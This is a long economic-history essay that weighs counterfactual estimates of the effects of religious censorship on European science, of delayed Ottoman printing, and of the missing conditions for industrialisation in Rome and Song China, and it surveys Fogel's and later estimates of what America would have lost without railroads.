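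The harm done by the missing books is harder to measure. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert found that cities that printed forbidden authors attracted more famous people, but a rich and tolerant city would probably have printed such authors and attracted famous people anyway. In 2021 they also reported that these cities grew faster, but they dropped city growth from the paper's main findings when they revised it in 2023.

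Venice had almost no censorship until 1547. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, compares Venetian printers who had specialised in transgressive books with those who hadn't. According to Dewitte and colleagues' summary, those who had specialised in such books lost market share and became less willing to publish new authors.

### Cities on either side of a border

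Cabello (2024), in *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth*, counted famous scientists per head in 649 cities, using Wikidata biographies. Catholic and Protestant cities had followed similar trends before the Counter-Reformation. By the seventeenth century, Catholic-ruled cities had about 45 percent fewer scientists than if they had kept following the same trend as Protestant cities. Among 172 cities near the religious border, the shortfall was about 52 percent.

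The Low Countries come closest to an experiment. The revolt against Spain began in the south in 1566, when Protestantism had spread throughout the Dutch-speaking area. Spain won back the south largely because its troops marched up from Italy and water protected the north. Antwerp had produced more scientists than any other city in the region, but it fell far behind the Dutch towns in the following century. Antwerp also lost about half its people after the Spanish recaptured it in 1585, many of them to the Dutch Republic, so more than censorship changed. Cabello finds that the emigration of scientists had little lasting effect and that war and plague can't explain the decline.

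Most historians of science would resist Cabello's conclusion. He quotes Steven Shapin and Henry Kamen, who reject the idea of an antiscientific Church and of an Inquisition that could steer Spanish culture. Leitão (2020), in *Inquisition and science*, thinks research on the subject is still at an early stage. Centuries of anti-Spanish propaganda may also have influenced who became famous. Cabello answers this objection by comparing Catholic cities less than 100 kilometres apart, where such prejudice should matter less. Cities with an Inquisition tribunal did about 30 percent worse than those without.

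His results are also evidence against blaming Catholicism itself. Once he controls for tribunals and for states that tolerated no Protestants, the remaining effect of Catholic rule is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cities under full Calvinist control did about 25 percent worse than other Protestant cities. The important factor seems to have been the ability to enforce a doctrine, and Catholic rulers were better organised to do so.

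Spain had its own Inquisition, older than the Roman one. *The Inquisition and the decline of Spain* reports that Spanish authors collaborated less and produced less science immediately after a crackdown in 1559, in the middle of a golden age for literature and painting. In *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) used more than 67,000 trials held between 1480 and 1820 and found that municipalities where the Inquisition had been more active now have lower incomes, less schooling and less trust. They estimate that Spanish output would be about 4 percent higher if the Inquisition had never existed. In *Long-run effects of the Spanish Inquisition*, Vidal-Robert (2014) associated each additional thousand trials with urbanisation rates 3 to 5 percent lower.

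Inquisitors may have gone to places that were already different. Confiscated property helped to pay for the courts, so they had some reason to prefer rich towns. If they did, the true damage would be larger than the estimate. But two centuries have passed since the last of these trials, and many other things could have kept the same towns poor.

### Universities and a divided papacy

Institutions tied to the Church could also help an economy grow. Davide Cantoni and Noam Yuchtman's *Medieval Universities, Legal Institutions, and the Commercial Revolution* (2014) uses an unusually good test of this. In 1378 the Church split between a pope in Rome and another in Avignon. France backed Avignon, so German scholars in Paris who were loyal to Rome had good reason to go home, and the Roman pope authorised universities for them in Germany. Heidelberg opened in 1386 and others soon followed.

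Cantoni and Yuchtman measured commerce by the dates on which German towns gained the right to hold a market. From 1386, towns gained this right at an increasing rate, and the change was greatest where the distance to the nearest university had shrunk most. Places whose distance hadn't changed showed no such increase, though the two groups had followed similar trends before then. The likely reason is that people trained in Roman and canon law at the universities made courts and contracts more dependable. Market charters don't record how much was sold, and the study covers trade, not science.

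In Cabello's seventeenth-century data, the number of scientists grew much faster in cities with a university, but among Catholic cities, those with a university had almost no advantage. Universities were easy to supervise, and the authorities feared that Protestant ideas would spread there.

### Why Ottoman printing came late

Outside Europe, the best-known case of religious obstruction is the ban on printing in the Ottoman Empire. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s, Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and Muslims had to wait until 1727 to print. That year, Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, an Ottoman official, to print books in Turkish on non-religious subjects. This was more than 270 years after Gutenberg, but the ban may not explain the whole delay.

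Kathryn Schwartz doubts that the Ottoman sultans banned printing. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), she points out that nobody has produced the text of either supposed decree, and she traces the story to European writers, especially the French traveller André Thevet, who published it in 1584. Jewish refugees from Spain had been printing in Istanbul since about 1500, and in 1588 Murad III protected European merchants who imported printed books in Arabic. The missing texts don't prove that no sultan issued a ban, but the printing and the imports don't fit a general religious hostility to print.

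Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argue in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012) that Ottoman sultans restricted mass printing in Arabic script because allowing it would have reduced their revenue. The sultans relied on religious scholars to persuade people that their rule was legitimate, which made taxes cheaper to collect. The scholars' influence depended partly on their control over how knowledge was passed on, and cheap books would have weakened it. Gunpowder posed no such threat, and the Ottomans adopted it quickly. By 1450 European rulers depended less on the Church's endorsement, so they had less reason to restrict printing. By the eighteenth century the sultans had found other supporters and could allow printing.

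This explains why Hebrew presses were acceptable and why Müteferrika had to avoid religion. But a motive for restricting print isn't evidence that a sultan restricted it, and Schwartz objects that the restriction is poorly documented. If Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin are right, the restriction was also part of how the empire was governed, so removing it would change other parts of Ottoman history too.

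Little was printed after the 1727 permit, which suggests that the lack of permission had not been the only obstacle. Müteferrika printed seventeen titles, and after his death in the 1740s the press produced almost nothing for about forty years. Arabic type was expensive because most letters change shape according to their position in a word, and a large manuscript trade already supplied readers. If the permit had come earlier, the press might well have started sooner but stayed small.

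### From one country to a civilisation

Extrapolating Blasutto and de la Croix's estimate into a no-obstacle graph gives implausible results. In their simulations, the gap between average log output with and without censorship grows by about 0.6 every seventy years, so the ratio between the two outputs grows by a factor of 1.8 each time. After a thousand years at that rate, an uncensored scholar would have more than 5,000 times as many publications as a censored one. If the censored scholar had 27, the Italian median for 1680–1749, the uncensored scholar would have about 140,000. Limits on authors' time and on demand for books would have stopped the growth long before that.

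The estimate doesn't apply to Europe as a whole either. Between 1470–1539 and 1680–1749, the number of published scholars in Blasutto and de la Croix's European data rose from 1,320 to 5,602, while the median output per scholar hardly changed. So European scholarship grew while the typical Italian scholar published less and less. Work that was dangerous in Italy continued elsewhere. Galileo's last great book came out in Leiden in 1638, five years after his conviction. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in countries where the Jesuits, who opposed the idea of infinitely small quantities, could not stop them. The historian Amir Alexander has argued that there would be no calculus if the Jesuits had had their way.

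The Church had been more relaxed before the Reformation. Even in 1533, Pope Clement VII heard about Copernicus's theory and liked it, and the ban came only in 1616. So the Index can't explain anything that went wrong in the Middle Ages, and removing it after 1544 would leave the religious conflict that produced it. That conflict did damage of its own by dividing Protestant universities from Catholic ones, and abolishing the Index would not have made them hire each other's professors. *Winners and Losers from the Protestant Reformation*, by De la Croix and Morault, traces professors whose careers linked universities because they taught at more than one. Just before the Reformation, 27.5 percent of these links joined a university that would turn Protestant to one that would stay Catholic. The share fell to 6 percent in the seventeenth century and 4 percent in the eighteenth.

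Dewitte and colleagues estimate the loss at 24 percent of scientists in Italy and about 7 percent in the other states they studied, so the loss across all these states together must lie between the two. As a rough guess, two centuries of research with 7 to 24 percent fewer scientists is equivalent to losing 14 to 48 years of work. The delay could be longer, because discoveries build on one another, or shorter, because someone else often finds what a missing scientist would have found.

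## Why Rome and Song China did not industrialise

In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria, a Greek engineer in Roman Egypt, described a hollow ball that spun when steam escaped from it. Many people have concluded that Rome came close to an industrial revolution, the change from an economy that runs on muscle, firewood, wind and water to one that runs on fossil fuels and machines. According to Open Culture's *The Advanced Technology of Ancient Rome*, the Romans saw what steam could do but dismissed it as a novelty. The Archaeologist reports a more careful claim by Tassios, president of a Greek society for the study of ancient technology, that Greek engineers came very close to driving a pump with steam but never did.

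The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke went much further, according to Marchant's *Steam power* (2010): he thought the Greeks could have reached the moon by 400 AD if the Romans hadn't destroyed their culture. Clarke had also seen the Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek device for astronomical calculation that divers found in a shipwreck. In a passage quoted in CounterPunch's *Why Was the Antikythera Mechanism So Far Ahead of its Time?* (2023), he wrote that with more insight "the industrial revolution might have begun a thousand years before Columbus". Clarke saw Rome as the obstacle, whereas the Dark Ages graph shows it as the high point that Christianity cut short.

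### Hero's spinning ball

In Hero's device, a fire heats water in a sealed cauldron. A pipe carries steam through the lid into a ball, which turns on the end of the pipe and on a pivot opposite. The steam escapes through two bent tubes on opposite sides of the ball, facing opposite ways, and pushes the ball round the way water turns a lawn sprinkler.

In Heron's steam engine, the joint where the pipe enters the ball has to hold in the steam without being so tight that friction wastes the power. Keyser's *A New Look at Heron's "Steam Engine"* adds that the ball spins too fast for simple gears to slow it down and has too little inertia to turn steadily under a changing load. Lewis's *Hero's steam engine* describes a working model that reached 5,400 revolutions a minute. Through a gearbox, it lifted 200 to 300 grams by half a metre in 15 to 18 seconds, which is about 0.1 watts. A labourer can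 keep up roughly 75 watts all day, so replacing one person would take about 750 of these models, all burning fuel.

Keyser doubts that Hero wanted an engine. Hero knew about water wheels and described a small windmill, so he could have aimed a jet of steam at a wheel with vanes, which would have worked better. Keyser thinks the steam-driven ball was an experiment against Aristotle, who held that nothing can set itself moving without pushing against something stationary outside it. Hero never explains what the ball was for, so Keyser is guessing from its design, but his guess accounts for features that would be strange mistakes in an engine.

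Anton Howes, in *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?*, found many accounts from the fifteenth century onwards of craftsmen directing a jet of steam at a lamp flame to bend glass or do fine metalwork. The engines that eventually pumped out mines instead cooled the steam so that it condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure did the work. Tassios's claim is strongest for this kind of engine, because Hero's pumps already had cylinders, pistons and valves, though as far as anyone knows, no ancient engineer tried letting steam into a cylinder.

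### Britain's path, and what Rome had of it

In *Collections*, Bret Devereaux (2022), a historian of the ancient world, traces how Britain industrialised and compares it with Rome. He argues that each new machine needed a workable design and a use for which even a bad first version was profitable at the time.

His account begins with a shortage of trees. Only about 15 percent of England was wooded by 1000, and he says wood became so scarce that people turned to coal from the sixteenth century. This is the weakest part of his account. Warde (2025), in *The rise of coal*, reports that the supply of firewood kept growing by about 0.1 percent a year until the mid-eighteenth century. Coal output grew by well over 1 percent a year and overtook firewood in the 1660s and 1670s. *The fear of wood shortage and the reality of woodland in Europe* also rejects a general shortage before the later eighteenth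 century. Coal was cheaper for anyone who lived near a mine or a port, because a wagonload of firewood is partly water and air, a miner produces more fuel in an hour than a woodcutter, and woods take up land that could grow food.

Some Romans made the same choice. *The Use of Coal for Ferrous Metallurgy in Roman Britain*, a Cambridge thesis from 2025, identifies coal in the waste from a second-century smithy at Aldborough in Yorkshire, and also suggests that wood had not run out. But miners in Roman Britain dug coal from near the surface, and most of the empire's customers lived far away. Ships could carry coal down the coast from Newcastle to London, but they would have had to sail round Spain to supply the city of Rome.

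As British miners exhausted the shallow seams, they dug below the water table and their mines flooded. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump them out. A boiler fills a cylinder with steam while a weight on the far end of a rocking beam pulls the piston up. Then a spray of cold water condenses the steam, and the atmosphere drives the piston down and lifts the pump rod. Air presses on every square metre with the weight of about ten tonnes, so a piston half a metre across can pull with up to two tonnes of force. The engine burned so much fuel that it was worth running only at coal mines, where coal cost almost nothing.

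Roman mines were deep and wet too, and *Machines, power and the ancient economy* (Wilson 2002) shows that Romans were using water power in mining by the first century AD. But they mined mostly for precious metals, so a Newcomen engine at a Spanish silver mine would have needed a constant supply of fuel from elsewhere, and men or animals could probably have done the pumping for less.

It is less certain that steam had to begin at a coal mine. In the 1690s, Thomas Savery sold a simpler engine that sucked water up a pipe by condensing steam. It could raise water this way by less than nine metres, too little for deep mines, but it was cheap to build. Howes lists people who used such engines to run fountains, drain marshes and raise seawater for Italian saltworks, and they were still in use in the 1780s. He also found a forerunner from 1615 by the French engineer Salomon de Caus. The sun heated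 copper vessels and drove water out of them into a fountain, and when the vessels cooled at night they drew in more. The fountain refilled only once a day, so it was still a long way from a source of power. But de Caus knew nothing of atmospheric pressure and explained the effect by the old doctrine that nature abhors a vacuum. Perhaps, then, an engineer didn't need seventeenth-century physics to get started, and Hero was a little closer to Savery than the usual history suggests.

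James Watt's main improvement was to condense the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. Going by figures in The New Atlantis' *The Most Useful Man Who Ever Lived*, his engine of 1778 raised two to four times as much water per bushel of coal as a good Newcomen engine. This meant owners could afford to run engines away from the coalfields. Watt's engines needed large, strong, accurately round cylinders, and Britain benefited from three centuries of competition to make better cannon. The ironmaster John Wilkinson, who had developed a new way of boring cannon, bored cylinders for Watt. The Romans had no cannon, and without cast iron they would have had to make engine parts in bronze or develop new metalworking methods first.

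The last requirement was a big industry that could use rotary motion. Spinning took at least 80 percent of the labour of turning fibre into cloth, and the flying shuttle made it even more of a bottleneck by speeding up weaving. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of 1765 let one person spin many threads at once by turning a crank, so spinners could use extra power to make more thread. Factory owners used water power first and added steam as they ran out of good rivers. Roman spinners had hand-held spindles but no spinning wheels, and Roman looms were too slow to use all the thread that even a spinning wheel could have supplied.

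Coal influenced the location of factories less than this sequence suggests. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compares the growth of English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, and nearness to coal explained very little. Mokyr (2021) attributes those skills mostly to British apprenticeship. But every English county could buy tools and iron from places with cheap coal, so the comparison can't show how England would have done without it.

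### One path or many

Devereaux concludes that Rome had none of the conditions. He sees no plausible route to industrialisation that didn't begin with coal and textiles, though he admits he can't rule one out. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, objects in *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?* (The Roots of Progress) that this account makes industrialisation depend too much on luck. He finds it implausible that, if Britain had had little coal, the world would still be pre-industrial three hundred or even a thousand years later, because people in the eighteenth century were solving problems in so many fields at once.

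Crawford is right that a list of lucky steps proves less than it seems to. Any route looks improbable once someone lists every step, and we can't infer from the improbability of Britain's route how many others there were. But he also cites the long rise of world output as evidence of a deeper process, and this argument is much weaker. We only have the record of a history in which Britain had coal, and that record would look the same whether or not the coal was essential.

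Crawford himself thinks Rome lacked nearly everything it needed, including windmills, spinning wheels, cast iron, mechanical clocks, compasses, printing presses and an experimental method. Wealth, skills, knowledge, markets and communications help one another grow, and in Rome they were all growing slowly. He thinks that if Rome had survived, it might have industrialised within some centuries by inventing much the same things as medieval and early modern Europe. The two writers disagree about how much depended on British geology, but both think Rome was nowhere near industrialising.

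*Romae Industriae* is more optimistic about Rome. It points out that the empire ruled Britain, including its coal, for over three hundred years, and that Roman potteries, some of which could fire 40,000 pots at once, could have used the fuel. Romans also had uses for rotary power outside textiles, in grain mills, sawmills, bellows and ore hammers. Wilson's *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world* supports part of this. Far more water mills survive per century from Roman times than from the early Middle Ages, with a peak in the second and third centuries, even though shifting rivers have had longer to destroy the Roman ones. This makes it hard to argue that Romans had no interest in machines.

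*Romae Industriae* argues that the Romans lacked ideas, and that the only invention they were missing may have been the printing press. Cheap copies of technical books could have reached craftsmen and weakened the contempt for manual work that slavery encouraged. The paper says a press would have needed no new materials, because Romans already pressed grapes and olives. But cheap books also need something cheap to print on. Gutenberg had paper, a Chinese invention that Rome never acquired, so Rome was missing at least two inventions.

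The essay is more convincing on wages. Slave owners had to buy and feed their slaves, so they had a reason to save labour, although historians have often argued that slaves were too cheap for anyone to bother. Planters in the American South adopted the cotton gin eagerly. The finding that English industry grew in low-wage counties also suggests that cheap labour does not prevent industrialisation. Slavery may have done more harm by making craft work shameful. In Helen Dale's novel *Kingdom of the Wicked*, discussed in an essay on the website Reaction, Archimedes survives the Roman siege of Syracuse and Rome industrialises. Dale starts the process early in the second century BC, before Rome's conquests brought in huge numbers of slaves. This is sensible but creates a problem of cotenability, because the same conquests created the vast single market that makes Rome look like a candidate for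 industrialisation.

### What Song China had

The Song dynasty, which ruled China from 960 to 1279, is a much better candidate for early industrialisation than Rome. Its population passed 100 million, and its capital, Kaifeng, had perhaps a million people. Merchants used paper money, and printers made books from carved wooden blocks and sold them in large numbers. An artisan named Bi Sheng invented movable type in the 1040s, four centuries before Gutenberg. China also had cast iron, the compass, efficient horse collars, the spinning wheel and a water-driven mechanical clock, which are most of the items on Crawford's list. Song China had printing and still did not industrialise, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that Rome needed only a printing press.

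In the 1960s, the historian Robert Hartwell estimated from tax records that China produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, several times what England and Wales produced in the early eighteenth century. Donald Wagner, a historian of Chinese metallurgy, has since argued that the records can't support such a precise figure, though he accepts that the industry grew enormously. Even if Hartwell's figure is right, it comes to little more than a kilogram per person, compared with roughly four in England and Wales in about 1720.

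China had more of the steps in Devereaux's sequence than Rome did. Ironworks in the north burned coal, and by the late thirteenth century Chinese armies had metal guns. In 1313 the official Wang Zhen described a water-powered machine with 32 spindles for twisting hemp thread. He also described water-driven bellows whose wheel, crank and rods moved a blowing board back and forth. Joseph Needham, a historian of Chinese science, pointed out that a steam engine uses much the same linkage in reverse.

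Invasions explain part of why Song China did not industrialise. The Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, took Kaifeng in 1127, and the northern ironworks lost their best market. The Mongols completed their conquest of the south in 1279. A no-obstacle graph for the Song that left out both invasions would be more plausible than the one for Rome. But the south remained rich, populous and inventive for a century and a half after Kaifeng fell, and it still did not industrialise.

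### The treasure fleets

The better-known obstacle in Chinese history is the Ming court's decision to end Zheng He's voyages. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral led seven expeditions across the Indian Ocean with up to 28,000 men. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), argues that only a unified empire can make this kind of mistake. One faction at court could stop all of China's fleets, whereas Columbus, after several refusals, could keep looking for a European ruler who would pay.

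Diamond is right about the difference in politics, but the voyages differed from later European expansion. Zheng He carried gifts and envoys, brought back tribute and displayed the emperor's power, at great cost to a treasury that also had to fund the defence of the northern frontier against the Mongols. The Ming had banned private overseas trade in 1371, well before the first voyage, and they partly lifted the ban in 1567. Chinese merchants then sold silk and porcelain for large amounts of American silver, so the end of the fleets did not permanently cut China off from overseas trade. Ocean voyages were not enough to produce steam engines either. Portugal and Spain led the way across the oceans, but neither industrialised early.

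### Five explanations for China

The Needham question is why modern science arose in Europe when China had for many centuries been better at putting knowledge of nature to practical use. Needham's answer was that China's officials governed too well for merchants to gain power, whereas in Europe merchants encouraged measurement and experiment. This is an explanation of the rise of modern science, so mechanisation still needs to be explained.

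Mark Elvin's *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973) argues that Chinese farmers came to get nearly as much from their land as anyone could without modern inputs, and that population growth then used up the surplus. Labour became cheap while materials and capital became expensive, so people had little reason to invent labour-saving machines. Elvin called this a high-level equilibrium trap. The theory fits the crowded China of 1800 better than the China of 1100. Another reason to doubt it is that low-wage English counties such as Lancashire mechanised, although their wages may still have been high by Chinese standards.

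In *The Needham Puzzle* (1995), the economist Justin Yifu Lin proposed that inventions once came from trial and error by farmers and craftsmen, so the country with the most people made the most inventions. Suppose each attempt is a random draw from a bell curve of quality. The best of 100 draws will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. Extra people help less and less, but science can shift the whole curve upwards. Lin thinks science began to do this in Europe in the seventeenth century, while China's ablest young men were memorising the Confucian classics for the civil service examinations. This explains how China could first lead and then fall behind. The explanation is weaker if apprenticeship mattered as much to British industry as Mokyr says, because then skilled craftsmen were still making many of the inventions.

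Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest part of China, the Yangzi delta, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. England then pulled ahead because it had conveniently located coal and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas instead of growing them at home. China's main coalfields were in the north-west, far from the delta. The mines there were dry, and miners worried more about fires than floods, so they had little use for a Newcomen pump. Pomeranz's account agrees closely with Devereaux's.

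Estimates of output per person suggest that China fell behind Europe earlier than Pomeranz argued. *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (2018), by Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li, puts China's output per person at about $1,000 in 1020, in 1990 prices, probably the highest in the world. On these figures, Italy had overtaken China by 1300, and by 1750 the leading parts of Europe were so far ahead that even the wealthy Yangzi delta was poorer. By 1850 China's output per person had fallen to about $600. After the economist Peter Solar found errors in the calculations, Broadberry, Guan and Li published corrected figures in 2021, but still dated the divergence to before the Industrial Revolution. All such estimates depend on patchy records of land, harvests and population. If they are roughly right, steam and colonial cotton widened a gap that already existed. The estimates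 don't show what caused industrialisation, since the Dutch were richer than the British in 1700 but industrialised later.

Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe industrialised because it was politically divided but intellectually united. Scholars wrote to one another across borders, and a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory or publish there, as Galileo did with his last book. A Chinese scholar who offended the emperor had nowhere comparable to go. India was often divided too, so division alone can't have been enough. Mokyr's case therefore depends on the shared community of scholars, which is much harder to measure than political division.

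The absence of a Christian Church was not enough to make China industrialise, just as it was not enough to produce a scientific revolution there, though the Church could still have done harm in Europe. China also had censorship. In the 1770s and 1780s, the Qianlong emperor's officials destroyed more than two thousand works while compiling an imperial library.

### Only one success

Cases like Rome and China can show that a factor was not enough to cause industrialisation. China, for example, had printing and didn't industrialise. To show that coal was unnecessary, we would need a society that industrialised independently without it. None exists, because Britain's methods spread across the world before anyone else could find their own. Switzerland built a large cotton industry on water power with hardly any coal, but it copied British machines. Its success shows that a country could adopt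 the new methods without coal, but adopting them is easier than inventing them.

Even Britain's lead over its neighbours may owe something to chance. The economic historian Nick Crafts, quoted in Reaction, argued that if breakthroughs come partly at random, the first country to make them need not have been the best prepared. Suppose that in each year of the eighteenth century England had a 2 percent chance of making the decisive inventions and France a 1.5 percent chance. England would be more likely to come first, but France would still do so about 43 percent of the time, and historians would then try to explain the result by what was special about France.

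## American growth without railroads

The arguments so far take an obstacle out of history and estimate how much faster growth would have been. Economists have also done the reverse, taking out something that supposedly caused growth and calculating how much poorer the country would have been. The best-known case is the American railroad. Railroads and the boat and wagon operators that competed with them published what they charged and carried, so it is much easier to describe America without trains than Europe without the Church.

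By 1960 many historians thought that railroads were indispensable to American growth. The economist W. W. Rostow, who divided economic development into stages, called them "historically the most powerful single initiator of take-offs". The evidence looked overwhelming. Chicago had overtaken St. Louis because it had better rail connections. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as trains, but by 1889 trains carried five times as much as boats.

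Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, accepted these facts but denied that they proved the point. Suppose a Chicago merchant makes nine cents on each bushel of wheat he sends east. If a train carries it for two cents less than a boat, his profit rises by 22 percent, and he and all his rivals will switch to trains. But two cents on every bushel sent east in 1890 comes to only $3.3 million, when the gross national product (GNP) was about $12 billion. A new technology can therefore completely replace an old one while making the country hardly any richer.

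### The price of doing without

Robert Fogel, who later won a Nobel Prize, proposed to measure the social saving, the extra cost a society would have borne in a given year without a certain technology:

social saving = (unit cost without it − unit cost with it) × quantity actually used

Fogel chose 1890 because railroads were more efficient then than in any earlier year. He began with the long haul of grain and meat from the big Midwestern markets to the cities of the East and South. If wagons had been the only alternative, moving 12.7 million tons of wheat and corn 900 miles, at an extra 25 cents per ton-mile, would have cost about $2.9 billion more. Fogel thought livestock and road repairs would raise this to $4 billion, a third of GNP.

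But every one of those Midwestern markets was on navigable water, and so were most of the cities they supplied. Water routes were longer, averaging 1,574 miles against 926 by rail, but shipping by boat cost less per mile. At Fogel's rates, the whole trade would have cost about $49 million by water, compared with the $87 million that shippers actually paid. Rail was therefore more expensive on freight charges alone, but Fogel also estimated the costs that those charges left out.

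| Cost of using water instead | How Fogel estimated it | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Freight charges | Rates multiplied by distances | −38 |
| Lost cargo | Insurance at 1 percent of value | 6 |
| Reloading between vessels | Two transfers at 50 cents a ton | 16 |
| Slow boats and frozen canals | Keeping an extra half-year's shipments in stock | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from water | A tenth of the goods, for 50 miles | 20 |
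| Public spending on waterways | 6 percent interest on $293 million | 18 |
| Social saving | | 70 |

Fogel accounted for the slowness of water transport and its winter closures by estimating the cost of filling eastern warehouses before the ice came. Ice closed the northern waterways for about five months a year, which historians had treated as a decisive advantage for railroads. Fogel put the cost at $48 million, including storage and interest on the goods.

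The total is 0.6 percent of GNP, which Fogel rounded up to 1 percent. A loss of that size would have set the economy back by about three months. Errors in the rail rates hardly matter, because even if trains had carried everything free, the saving would have been only 1.3 percent. Fogel also thought his method overstated the railroads' value, because it assumes that without them people would have kept shipping the same goods between the same places. In practice, they would have grown more food near the coast.

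### The last few miles

Fogel's book *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) added the journey from the farm to the Midwestern market, where the alternative to rail was often a wagon. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck 2025) gives the book's rates as 23.1 cents per ton-mile for wagons and 0.63 cents for trains. At those rates, ten miles by wagon cost as much as 367 miles by rail. A ton of corn sold for about $13 in Chicago, so hauling it 56 miles by wagon would have used up the entire price.

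Nobody would have grown corn on those terms, so it makes no sense to credit the railroads with saving the cost of carting it. Fogel therefore made a second estimate, in which remote farmland went out of use, and the social saving for farm goods came to 2.7 percent of GNP. He then supposed that Americans would also have improved their roads and dug 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, which he planned from maps that showed the gradients. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, reports that these changes reduce the saving on shorter journeys within each region to as little as 0.8 percent of GNP. Fogel's estimate for all freight, with no adjustments, was 4.7 percent. If 1 percent of GNP is worth three months of growth, that is a little over a year.

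Most of the benefit came from replacing wagons, which accounts for 85 percent of Fogel's unadjusted figure, according to Leunig. The economist Albert Fishlow attributed only 8 percent of his own estimate to the trunk lines, which were the busiest but mostly ran where boats could also go.

Estimates for other countries mostly fit this explanation. Economic historians put the social saving in the early twentieth century at roughly 20 to 40 percent of national income in Mexico and Brazil, which had few useful waterways. The estimates for Russia and Colombia fit less well, at under 5 percent, perhaps because those countries built too few lines. These figures are all rough. Fishlow's estimate for the United States was about double Fogel's, even though Leunig thinks both men made reasonable assumptions.

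A social saving also measures a technology's value in a single year, which can be far below its later value. By one estimate that Leunig cites, steam engines were worth only 0.2 percent of British output in 1800, when there were still very few of them.

### What farmland was worth

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, looked at farmland prices instead of freight bills, which record only what people shipped. Workers and money can move to wherever they earn most, but land can't move, so the benefit of cheaper transport should end up in the price of land.

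It isn't enough to compare counties that had a railroad with counties that had none. A new line in Ohio may help a farmer in Kansas and take customers away from a river town in Kentucky. Donaldson and Hornbeck therefore worked out the cheapest route between every pair of counties, by any mixture of train, boat and wagon, and gave each county *o* a score for its access to markets:

market access of *o* = sum over all other counties *d* of (cost of trading with *d*)^(−*θ*) × (population of *d*)

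A county scores highly if it can trade cheaply with many people, and *θ* sets how quickly customers count for less as the cost of trading with them rises. Between 1870 and 1890, land values rose faster in counties whose scores rose faster than those of other counties in the same state. Donaldson and Hornbeck then removed every railroad from the 1890 map, recalculated the scores and worked out what the land would have been worth. Its total value fell by 60 percent, equivalent to an annual loss of 3.2 percent of GNP.

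This estimate is close to Fogel's 2.7 percent, although the method was very different. But it changed a good deal between drafts. In their preliminary draft of 2012, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that land values would have fallen by 73 percent, with a loss of 6.3 percent of GNP. In their 2013 working paper, the estimated fall in land values was 64 percent. The agreement with Fogel is therefore only moderately strong evidence that either figure is right.

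### Factories that were too small

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) applied the same market access score to manufacturing, using census figures for 1,802 counties in 1860, 1870 and 1880. It defined a county's productivity as the value of what its factories sold minus the cost of their materials, labour and capital. Where market access rose by one standard deviation more than elsewhere, productivity rose by 20 percent more. The increase came from more factories using more materials, labour and capital, and factories did not become noticeably better at turning these inputs into goods.

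In a perfectly competitive economy, this expansion would have brought almost no net gain, because the last dollar of inputs would produce just a dollar of goods. But the average county's manufacturers spent only 80 cents on inputs for every dollar of sales. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take the difference as a sign of distortions, such as monopoly pricing and scarce credit, that keep factories too small. If so, another 80 cents of inputs would yield another dollar of goods, and anything that makes such factories expand creates a gain that doesn't appear in freight bills or land prices.

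In a distorted economy, Fogel's method therefore doesn't give an upper limit on the value of the railroads. He held shipments constant because he thought this exaggerated their value, but it also rules out any gain from expansion. In such an economy, the country's loss grows as business shrinks without trains.

The size of the loss therefore depends on how many people would have lived in the United States without railroads. Hornbeck and Rotemberg tried several answers for 1890:

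| Population without railroads | Loss of national productivity | Loss to the average worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 33% |
| A third lower | 14% | 22% |
| Half as large | 20% | 13% |
| Two thirds lower | 27% | None |

The second row roughly corresponds to a country without its white immigrants and their children. In the last row, people leave or never come until wages are as good as they were with railroads. Hornbeck and Rotemberg use this row as their main estimate but think the truth probably lies between the extremes. A loss of 27 percent equals about twelve years of productivity growth in manufacturing, but it doesn't mean that Americans would have been 27 percent poorer. By assumption, the remaining workers are no worse off, and those who stayed in Europe would have produced something there.

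Multiplying three numbers gives most of the 27 percent loss. Factories' sales exceeded their costs by an average of 13.2 cents per dollar, with larger counties weighted more heavily. Inputs fall by about two thirds, or 1.11 on a natural logarithmic scale. Total sales were 1.6 times national income, because firms also sell to one another. The product, 0.132 × 1.11 × 1.6, is 0.234 on the same logarithmic scale, or a loss of 21 percent. The rest comes from production shifting between counties with larger and smaller distortions.

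Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model gives almost the same fall in land values as Donaldson and Hornbeck's, worth 3.5 percent of GNP, and a similar fall in population. The two papers differ because the later one also includes the value of lost production beyond the cost of its inputs. Without distortions, that extra loss would be zero. If only manufacturing were distorted, it would be 16.5 percent instead of 27. Costs missing from the census would also look like distortions, and nineteenth-century figures for capital were particularly poor. Assuming no distortion in capital lowers the loss to 20 percent, so poor capital data can't explain most of the result, but other missing costs could matter more.

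### Larger firms and earlier motor vehicles

The economic historian Paul David had raised a related objection in 1969. As Guinnane and Wright recall in *Paul Allen David*, he insisted that economics should be a historical science. He argued that if an industry's costs fall as it grows, cheap transport both lowers the freight bill and lets firms grow large enough to produce more cheaply. He suggested that the true benefit might be ten times the social saving.

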